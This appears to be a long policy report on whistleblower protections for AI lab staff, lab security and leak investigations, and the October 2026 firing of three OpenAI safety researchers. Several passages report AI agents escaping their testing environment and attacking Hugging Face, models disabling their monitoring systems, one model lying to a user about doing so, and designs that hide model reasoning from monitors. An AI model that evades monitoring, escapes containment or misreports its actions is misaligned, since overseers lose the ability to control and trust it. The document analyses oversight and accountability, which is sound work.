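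According to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill covers employees and independent contractors who report inside the company or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. Someone whose employer retaliated could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department did not decide in time. They could get their job back and double their lost pay. A company could not use an employment contract to make them waive these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

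Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, judged that the bill already met most of what a strong law needs but could leave out evaluators contracted to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The bill covers contractors, but many evaluators are employed by an outside organisation and only that organisation has a contract with the lab, which is probably why they could be left out. The state-law gap would matter in California, where an employee who discovered that a lab had ignored its published framework would be reporting a breach of SB 53, not of federal law.

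The whistleblower bill was still in committee in July 2026, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on 3 August, lists only one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. State protections could also become less secure, because federal politicians have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted three such attempts in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

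### One warning and four recipients

Suppose a safety researcher at a large lab in San Francisco learns that managers have approved the design of a new model. She believes humans will not be able to monitor the model because its written reasoning will no longer show what it is doing. The company has not trained the model yet, and nobody has been hurt. She tells her manager, then the state attorney general, then an outside assessor such as METR, and finally a journalist.

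Her protection depends first on whether she is a covered employee. If her job is to find ways of monitoring models, she very probably is. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the plan creates a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. The company could reply that it has other safeguards and that an unreadable model is not necessarily dangerous. Her case would be much stronger with test results showing that an earlier model of the same kind had disabled its monitors than with only a general argument about what might go wrong.

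If she tells her manager and meets both conditions, SB 53 protects her. Section 1102.5 protects her too if she has reasonable cause to think that the plan breaks the law, for example because the company promised in its published framework that it will be able to monitor its models. Section 1102.5 would also protect a colleague who had the same reasonable cause but was not a covered employee. If that colleague feared a danger but suspected no violation, they would have only the company's own policy to rely on.

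The same two laws apply to reports made to the **state attorney general**, and the company cannot enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent a report that SB 53 protects. In October 2026, Bonta's department invited anyone with information about cybersecurity incidents or risks involving OpenAI, or about similar ones, to come forward. The invitation did not widen the legal protection.

Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law. SB 53 also protects reports of danger when no violation is suspected. If an employee included the model's design in such a report to the attorney general, SB 53 would forbid the company to punish her, but the federal immunity might not protect her from a trade secret lawsuit. She would be safer describing the danger and leaving out the design until a lawyer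 had advised her.

**The outside assessor.** None of these laws protects her if she takes confidential information to METR on her own initiative, because METR is not a public authority and its staff are not covered employees of the lab. This is true even though they may understand the problem better than anyone in the attorney general's office. She is safe only if the company has authorised the conversation, and even then there may be a dispute over how much it authorised.

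SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not cover her disclosure to the journalist either. Labour law might protect her if she and her colleagues talked to the press about their working conditions, but her warning is about risks to the public. Even if she revealed nothing confidential and only criticised the company, none of the whistleblower laws described here would clearly stop it from firing her.

The table shows the protection she has in California in each case.

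| Recipient | She fears a catastrophe but suspects no violation | She suspects a violation of law |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | SB 53, if she is a covered employee | Section 1102.5, whatever her job; also SB 53 if she is a covered employee and the violation is of that Act |
| State attorney general | SB 53, if she is a covered employee | The same laws, plus federal immunity for trade secrets disclosed in confidence |
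| Outside assessor | None | None |
| Journalist | None | None |

The order of her disclosures also matters. If she goes to METR first and the company fires her for it, she has little basis for a lawsuit. If she has already told her manager and the attorney general, she can argue that those protected reports contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her for the METR conversation alone. It might do so by showing that it had a clear rule and had fired others for similar breaches. This would be harder if it had tolerated such conversations until she annoyed someone senior.

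The company also has a much easier case if she gave METR a trade secret it did not need. She might do best to make the protected reports in writing, keep them separate from anything she says to outsiders, and ask for permission before contacting an assessor. But if the company refuses, California law gives her no way to get an independent expert's opinion on its confidential evidence without risking her job.

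### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the cyberattack that its agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their testing environment, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies. Because these claims concern neglected evidence rather than retaliation against people who pointed it out, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not its whistleblower laws.

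Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) reported that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. Pravda.ru is a weak source, and the claim does not appear in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

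Bonta's account of his investigation gives a practical reason to protect insiders. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to detail all the incidents it knew of. He also says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a state that can subpoena documents may need an employee to tell it which ones to ask for.

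## Tighter security and leak investigations, 2025 to summer 2026

In 2025, OpenAI employees became less likely to know which internal documents existed, and so less able to tell an attorney general which ones to demand. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes a July Financial Times report, based on several unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and was vetting its staff more closely. The company had been strengthening its security since 2024, the year it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had complained that its security was far too weak.

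### Why the labs tightened

OpenAI sped up its security work after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. But distillation requires only the answers that any customer can get, so OpenAI could not prevent it by hiding projects from its own engineers. Futurism found OpenAI's explanation vague and suggested that government work might be a factor, since the company had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense about a month earlier.

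Court cases show more clearly what insiders take. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, taking more than 1,000 files. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to combine thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training large models.

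Soon after the first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that he circulated a document that November claiming experience with Google's computing platform and adding that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The material was valuable because it explained how to build something, the kind of know-how RAND's researchers consider hardest to contain.

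A San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

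Prosecutors still asked for nearly six years in prison, and Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The jury's finding of theft still stands, but prosecutors did not prove that Ding knowingly worked for the Chinese state. It is still reasonable to fear state espionage, because a professional spy would probably be harder to catch than Ding was. But his case mainly supports ordinary controls on copying, since he was able to move files to a personal account for months.

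xAI had less success when it tried to hold a rival responsible for what departing engineers took. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had brought source code and other secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and relied instead on eight employees having left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

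xAI tried again, and in June Lin dismissed the case for good. She reasoned that asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explained. A lab may therefore find it hard to recover anything from the company that hires its engineers, which gives it more reason to stop them from copying files in the first place.

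*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI halted some internal activities involving a new model because of the cyber threat it might pose. If a model can break into other companies' systems, a lab has a safety reason to limit which employees may run it, whether or not a rival would want to copy it.

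### Controls on copying and controls on knowledge

Anthropic's published security measures are mostly about model weights. In May 2025, it introduced a stricter tier of protections called ASL-3, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Anthropic said it was using more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and computers can run only approved software.

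Anthropic also limits how much data can flow out of the systems where it keeps the weights. Weight files are so large that stealing one under this limit would take a long time, and security staff might notice. The limit would not stop someone from sending out a three-page memo, or stop an employee from learning about a project or arguing against it.

OpenAI adopted some similar controls. According to Dataconomy (2025), it moved proprietary technology onto offline computers, required fingerprint scans to enter certain office areas, and blocked internet connections unless someone had explicitly approved them. It also increased physical security at its data centres and hired more cybersecurity staff.

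Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI also limited how many employees could access sensitive information, such as new algorithms and products, and where they could discuss it. One employee described the secrecy as "very tight" and said "you either had everything or nothing", according to Design & Reuse.

That remark suggests that people on the project could see a great deal of it and everyone else could see nothing, which is a cruder arrangement than giving each engineer only the part they need. These accounts all come from the same newspaper report and its anonymous sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

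OpenAI's job notices are evidence that it employs people to look for threats among its own staff. In 2024 it advertised for an insider risk investigator and presented the role as part of its commitment to the White House. It later sought a security engineer to build systems that detect insider threats, including abuse of access and theft of intellectual property, and to give HR and Legal evidence for their investigations. It has also advertised for an investigator to look for leaks and insider activity in sensitive programmes and to write standards for handling evidence.

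These are normal jobs at a company with valuable secrets. But they could discourage employees from raising concerns, because HR and Legal were also two of the places where OpenAI's 2024 policy told staff to raise them. An employee can't easily tell whether Legal will later use what she reports to investigate her.

### How a leak investigation proceeds

Labs say little about their procedures, but leak investigations tend to follow a similar order. Investigators identify what leaked, list the people who had access to it, and compare company logs with what appeared in public. They then interview the people they suspect, may ask to see their personal devices, and pass their findings to whoever decides on the punishment.

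When a news article about OpenAI appears, the company's security team reportedly enters the text into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The system identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The claim surfaced by mid-February 2026 and comes from a single source who spoke to The Information. It is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. In its notice for the security engineer, OpenAI did ask for someone who would use AI to improve the company's security, but that could refer to many things other than leak investigations.

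A list of people with access can leave out the leaker. An employee may have heard about a document without opening it, and a journalist may have got the information from an investor, a supplier or a former employee. The hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 would not have appeared on a list of staff. An AI search can also find the wrong document, since the same fact may be in a slide deck, a meeting summary and a dozen chat messages, each with different readers. Because such a search takes little effort, a company could run one after every unfavourable article, including articles based on legally protected disclosures.

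Logs help investigators shorten the list. They may show who opened a file just before an article appeared, who copied or printed it, and whether the published wording matches a particular draft. But they record which badge or account was used, which doesn't always reveal who used it. While Ding was in China promoting his company, he had an intern use his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

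Even accurate logs can leave several innocent people under suspicion. Suppose 401 employees could open a document and one of them gave it to a journalist.

- The leaker opened it in the week before the article appeared, and so did 10% of the 400 innocent employees, for ordinary work. That leaves 41 suspects, of whom 40 are innocent.
- The leaker also copied text from it, as did 5% of those 40. That leaves three suspects, two of them innocent.

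If the company picks one of the three, it has a two-in-three chance of firing the wrong person, even though every log was correct. The number of innocent suspects could be higher, because people who open a document to work on it are also more likely to copy from it. If the leaker only heard about the document from a colleague, everyone on the list is innocent.

Investigators may then be tempted to consider motive, which puts anyone who has criticised the project at risk. Suppose the company stops after the first check and finds that 4 of the 41 suspects are known critics. Even if critics are five times as likely to leak as their colleagues, each has only about a 9% chance of being the leaker. If the company singled out one of them, it would probably be wrong, and other employees would learn that criticism attracts suspicion.

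In an interview, a suspect can provide information missing from the logs, such as that a manager gave her permission to share the document. But people also forget whom they emailed months earlier, or refuse to name colleagues who had nothing to do with the leak, and investigators can mistake either for dishonesty. OpenAI counted it against Aschenbrenner that he could not at first remember who had received his document. A company's lawyers represent the company, so an employee who treats them as neutral may say more than she should.

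Searching personal devices is the most intrusive part of an investigation. A company can normally search its own laptops, but it usually needs an employee's consent to inspect her phone, and consent means little if she will lose her job for refusing. The phone may contain messages to her doctor, her lawyer or a regulator. An investigator looking for a leak to a newspaper could discover a legally protected report to the attorney general. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the search to certain dates and contacts and having an outside examiner conduct it. Phone inspections later became part of the dispute over OpenAI's October 2026 firings.

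Missing data can also mislead investigators. Many people set their messages to disappear for privacy, so a deleted conversation is weak evidence on its own.

xAI claimed to have much more than that against Xuechen Li, the engineer it sued in August 2025. According to NTD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft*, the company's security team noticed irregularities during a routine check, and the resulting investigation pointed to Li, who had resigned on 28 July. xAI alleged that he had copied documents from his work laptop to a personal system, after renaming and compressing the files, and had deleted his browser history and system logs.

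xAI sent Li a demand letter. The company said he changed the passwords to important accounts on 11 August and later claimed that he could not remember the new ones. On 14 and 15 August he met xAI's representatives at a law firm, with his criminal defence lawyer present, and admitted in a handwritten document that he had taken confidential information and trade secrets, according to PPC Land. This account comes from xAI's complaint. If it is accurate, the logs, Li's behaviour and his admission all indicated that he was responsible, so the company did not have to guess which of many people with access had taken the information.

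A lab in California does not normally have to prove that an employee leaked anything before dismissing her, and the decision often rests on weaker evidence. When xAI inferred from a cluster of departures that OpenAI had done something wrong, a judge asked for evidence of misconduct and rejected the case. No outsider demands such evidence when a lab dismisses an employee over a similar coincidence, unless she sues. The company must also decide how serious a breach was, because a researcher who forgot to remove one sensitive line from a safety paper and an engineer who sold source code may both have broken the same rule.

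### Dismissals at Meta and OpenAI

In February 2025, Meta fired about 20 employees for leaking. A spokesperson told Quartz that the company had reminded staff that leaking internal information violated its policies, "no matter the intent". The spokesperson also said Meta expected to dismiss more people. Meta did not disclose what the fired employees had leaked or to whom.

The firings followed a series of press reports about unannounced products and internal meetings, according to heise online's *Due to leaks to the media*. Someone had recorded a company-wide meeting at which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg spoke candidly about TikTok, artificial intelligence and Meta's future. People Matters' *Meta on a crackdown* asked whether Meta was protecting its strategy or controlling dissent.

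The leaks described in the press look mostly unrelated to AI safety. A recording of an executive's remarks, for example, may embarrass a company and interest its staff without warning anyone of a danger. But because Meta gave no details, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 20 had a more serious reason. A rule that ignores intent treats a person who exposed a hidden danger the same as one who passed on gossip. Such a rule is easy to apply consistently, which protects employees from favouritism, but any exception has to come from the law or a separate whistleblowing policy.

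The cases of Ding and Li differ because both men left their companies voluntarily and the accusations against them concerned business opportunities or a job at a competitor. Neither case, as reported, involved a warning about a dangerous system. The two cases justify controls on copying source code and technical files, but they give little reason to punish a researcher who discusses a safety problem with an independent expert.

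In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch, and her dissent was part of the dispute over the dismissal. The company accused her of discrimination, which she denies, and not of leaking, so her case is not evidence that OpenAI used leak investigations against a critic. It does show that limits on leak investigations would not by themselves protect everyone who objects, since a company can give other reasons for a dismissal.

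### Fewer people who can object

Compartmentalisation makes leak investigations more accurate, so an innocent employee is safer in a small group with good logs than in a large one. If only 21 people could open the document in the earlier example, the same two checks would leave an average of 0.1 innocent suspects instead of two.

Restricting a document to fewer readers makes dissent less likely. If the document describes a dangerous design and 2% of the lab's staff would object on reading it, a group of 401 would contain about eight objectors, while a group of 21 would have about a 65% chance of containing none. The real chance could be higher, because managers choose who joins a secret project and are likely to prefer people who believe in it. They could instead make sure that a sceptical safety researcher is always included, though this would add one more person who might leak.

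Someone inside the group who does object will find it harder to test her concern, because she cannot ask a friend on another team whether a result looks alarming without breaking the access rules. An anonymous hotline would do little to protect her anonymity, since only 20 other people could have written her report. If a journalist later published the same concern, the AI tool that OpenAI reportedly uses would also have a much shorter list of possible sources to search.

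People outside the project group may hear only a code name or a rumour, which is unlikely to give them the reasonable cause for belief that California's SB 53 requires for whistleblower protection. An employee who correctly guesses that a hidden project is dangerous could therefore have weaker legal protection than a colleague who has read the design and sees nothing wrong with it.

Controls on model weights have far less of this effect, because a lab can require two people to approve every copy of a model and still let hundreds of employees read the model's safety tests.

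## The October 2026 firings at OpenAI

OpenAI's September 2026 leak investigation concerned a model's design rather than its weights. On 1 October the company fired three of the safety researchers it had questioned, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they worked as the company then expected, and Korbak believes he was fired for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI systems. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information involved, so outsiders can judge the case only from the two sides' statements and some press reports.

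### The researchers and their work

All three studied how to tell whether an AI system is behaving safely. Much of this work depends on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI introduced them in late 2024. Researchers call the written reasoning a chain of thought, and monitorability is how well humans can follow what a model is doing by reading it. A model that is going to cheat on a test may write down its plan, which gives a person or another program a chance to catch it. Companies adopted the method because it made models better at mathematics and coding. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, called the safety benefit a "happy coincidence that we want to hang onto" in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

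A design change could remove this benefit. A reasoning model now relies largely on its own text to carry results from one stage of a long task to the next. Engineers could instead let it pass its internal numbers forward without turning them into words. That might make it more capable, because the numbers can hold more detail than a sentence, but people could not read them. This is a form of opaque recurrence, and researchers sometimes call the unreadable reasoning "neuralese".

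In 2025, before they worked together at OpenAI, the three started a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged companies to preserve readable reasoning. Korbak and Balesni were its lead authors, and their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI has since disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task. The Hans India reported in *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that in one case, GPT-6 Astra lied to the user about having done so.

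*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after the firings, gives the fullest description of their jobs. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he helped find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of misalignment, and he too took part in the Hugging Face investigation.

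Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. The term appeared in a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

All of them had been open about their views. In posts that thezvi collected, Balesni said he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". Korbak added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

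### From the summer proposals to the leak

In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

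By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that would hide a model's reasoning from humans. Balesni told the Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy only after removing company secrets.

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, but its staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. The company settled on a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team that worked with METR. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak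 exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Greenblatt therefore dealt with OpenAI's staff both as a METR contractor who could see some records of the attack and as an outsider who had written a proposal about future models. The proposal gave him a strong interest in a subject OpenAI guarded closely. The two subjects overlapped because investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. An authorised conversation about the logs could easily have turned into a discussion of why newer models were harder to read.

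On 1 September The Information, the news site that broke the story of the 2024 firings, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" in a post on X, but also voiced concern about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. The Free Press Journal reported that a Saudi national had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in an OpenAI meeting room. Nobody has publicly linked that case to the article about Astra, but it raises the possibility that the source was not an employee.

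OpenAI's security investigators called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes messages after a chosen time.

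OpenAI seems to have suspected that a researcher told Greenblatt about Astra's design and that Greenblatt told a reporter. Because of the disappearing messages, no one could tell from the phones whether a researcher had told Greenblatt. Greenblatt denied telling a reporter, saying to the Journal, "I take confidentiality very seriously and never share such information with reporters." His denial does not settle whether anyone at OpenAI told him something they should not have. All three researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. However, Korbak was METR's technical contact and presumably had to pass on some non-public information, so he probably means that he shared nothing without permission.

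About a week after the phone inspections, OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October, the day the Journal first reported the firings. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, the Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, which was helping to analyse OpenAI's models. OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", but did not name them. It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with the outside organisation. The researchers say they did not tell the press about the firings, which would mean that someone else did.

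### What OpenAI told each of them

The researchers described their dismissals in their letter, in interviews with the Journal, and in posts on X quoted by The Indian Express. OpenAI responded in comments to reporters, including those in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The three say they never received a written explanation of what sensitive information they had mishandled.

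| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still developing | It did not link the firings to communication with METR. It had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason |
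| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked intellectual property | He worked with the knowledge of his managers, executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing material | The same comments about METR and Signal |
| Jasmine Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access, she asked the company to remove it, and she opened a sensitive email by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

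Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it fired him because of his communication with METR, but the company did not mention METR when it explained the firings to Fortune. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI objected to his use of Signal rather than to his cooperation with the investigators. Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages as a reason. But Korbak says nobody told him what he had said to METR that was wrong, or when, so he could not check whether he had broken a rule.

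Balesni's defence is that he had permission, which should be relatively easy to verify. If OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, a manager or a written message may be able to confirm it. The wording would matter, since permission to discuss a proposal does not necessarily cover sending a copy, and permission to do either does not necessarily cover using a private messaging app. Removing sensitive details also requires judgement, because an engineer at a rival lab might learn something just from knowing that OpenAI's researchers considered a particular design worth banning.

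Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox to help with recruiting, and that she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before the firings. The IT department did not remove it, and she could not do so herself. Her phone showed the executive's messages mixed in with her own. In September she opened a sensitive email meant for the executive. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access, and did not share its contents with anyone.

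Wang says OpenAI told her she had "repeatedly" accessed the executive's account. A log could show many connections even if she had knowingly opened only one message, because a phone's mail app checks every linked inbox automatically. But OpenAI later told the Journal that it did not have a problem with the access. Wang says the access was the only reason she was given for her firing, and OpenAI has not publicly given another.

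OpenAI might have objected to what was later done with something Wang read. In their letter, the three mention rumours inside the company about a shared "board-level memo". They say OpenAI never raised this with them and call it a mistaken assumption. Nothing public connects the memo to the email that Wang opened. If the company believed that one of them had passed a board document to an outsider, it had a far stronger reason for dismissal than a misdirected click, but also good reason to ask them about it first.

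### The letter of 8 October

The researchers published their letter a week after the firings, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI had evidently seen it before publication, because a research leader had already answered it in a memo to staff on 7 October. The three wrote mainly about the effect on their former colleagues and did not ask for their jobs back. They argued that if OpenAI could suddenly fire people for behaviour it had accepted a month earlier, everyone who remained was "left guessing where the line is".

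They denied being the source of The Information's article and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive, since the article "undermined our own work on cross-company limits" on designs that people cannot monitor. They did not explain how it did so, but Pachocki's worry about a race suggests one way. Competitors who read that OpenAI had gained performance from an opaque design would have more reason to try it themselves and less reason to sign an agreement against it.

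This is a fair point in their favour, but it does not prove much. Another employee with the same fears might have thought publicity would force OpenAI to change course. The argument also concerns only the motive for a deliberate leak, so it does not rule out that one of them let something slip to a trusted contact, who might then have repeated it.

Their first recommendation was that OpenAI keep the promise Sam Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The three feared that the company would use their firing as a pretext to end its work with METR or restrict what outside assessors could see.

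The second request was that OpenAI preserve the monitorability of its most capable models. The researchers wrote that as long as companies rely on reading a model's reasoning to keep it safe, OpenAI and its rivals should not pursue developments that make that reasoning harder to monitor. Of the three requests, this would require the biggest sacrifice from the company, because OpenAI might have to give up a design that improved its models, possibly while a competitor used it.

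They also asked OpenAI to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside organisations, to set out clearly how employees may work with those organisations, and to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns internally and externally. They asked the company to share the letter widely among staff.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a public statement, which Financial Express reproduced in full. They stood by the dismissals, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They did not describe the breach because, they said, OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and a public exchange was unlikely to resolve anything.

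The research leaders said that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They praised the three for challenging ideas and said the company had "championed their voices". They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If Wang's account of the email incident is complete, the incident was such a mistake, so OpenAI must believe either that her account is wrong or that she did something else.

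A company spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. This rules out a single disputed message as the reason for all three firings, but it is unclear whether each person had committed several violations or OpenAI was counting all three people's conduct together. The phrase "beyond what's outlined in the letter" could refer to facts the researchers knew and left out, or to accusations they had never heard. Thezvi pointed out that OpenAI did not claim to have told them what the additional breach was.

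The research leader said in the staff memo of 7 October that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI announced in the public statement that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it later disclosed a pilot with METR and Redwood, so the firings did not end that cooperation. OpenAI also agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". But the researchers had asked OpenAI not to go ahead with harmful developments, whereas a company that waits for an industry-wide commitment can carry on until its rivals agree to stop.

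Thezvi welcomed these statements but considered them weak evidence, since OpenAI would have expressed support for the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. In posts quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang noted that the leadership claimed to agree with the letter, and warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

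### A fair dismissal, unclear rules or a pretext

OpenAI could point to its January 2026 policy on raising concerns, which counted the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct, along with unauthorised disclosures to third parties. Messages that delete themselves are a particular problem during an official investigation. Korbak's chats with Greenblatt took place during an inquiry into a cyberattack, and California's attorney general opened his own investigation of the attack in September, followed by a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A company in that position needs to be able to show what its staff told an outside investigator. OpenAI has not given this reason publicly, but it would be a good one even if nobody leaked anything.

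A justified dismissal would also fit OpenAI's treatment of other critics. Hundreds of its employees signed the petition on pacing, and there are no public reports that it fired others for signing. It also gave Korbak a central role in the METR investigation, although he was openly unhappy with the company. OpenAI would have been unlikely to choose him if it had wanted to keep critics away from outside assessors.

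This explanation does not easily account for how little OpenAI told the three researchers themselves. Privacy and legal caution are sensible reasons not to publish evidence against former employees, and lawyers may also have advised against giving written reasons that the researchers could use in court. But a manager could still have told Korbak which message had caused the problem. When OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, it at least identified the document and the line it objected to.

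Unclear rules would explain much of what happened to Korbak and Balesni. The researchers described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and said OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". OpenAI's managers disagreed about METR's access, and it used an outside investigator who was also campaigning on the most sensitive subject in the company. Korbak told the Journal that disappearing messages were a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. If colleagues commonly used Signal to talk to outside researchers, and managers knew about it, he could reasonably have thought it was acceptable despite the written policy.

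Balesni considered a version of this explanation. After the Journal's longer report, he wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India. He had earlier claimed that OpenAI fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

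OpenAI says its policies were clear. The text of the policies that applied in July and August would help settle whether they were, as would the terms of its agreement with METR and the permission Balesni says he received. Even if the written rules were clear, the company would still have to show that it had enforced them. But confusion about contact with outside assessors does not explain Wang's dismissal, because the reason she was given concerned an executive's inbox.

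The argument that OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext starts with the three employees' work. Between them, they had worked on the petition to slow AI development, the METR investigation that embarrassed OpenAI, and the attempt to get rival labs to limit opaque designs. OpenAI fired them at the same hour, gave them different reasons, and later said it had no problem with the access that Wang says she was fired for. If an opaque design made Astra more powerful, OpenAI also had a commercial motive to remove employees who wanted the whole industry to abandon such designs.

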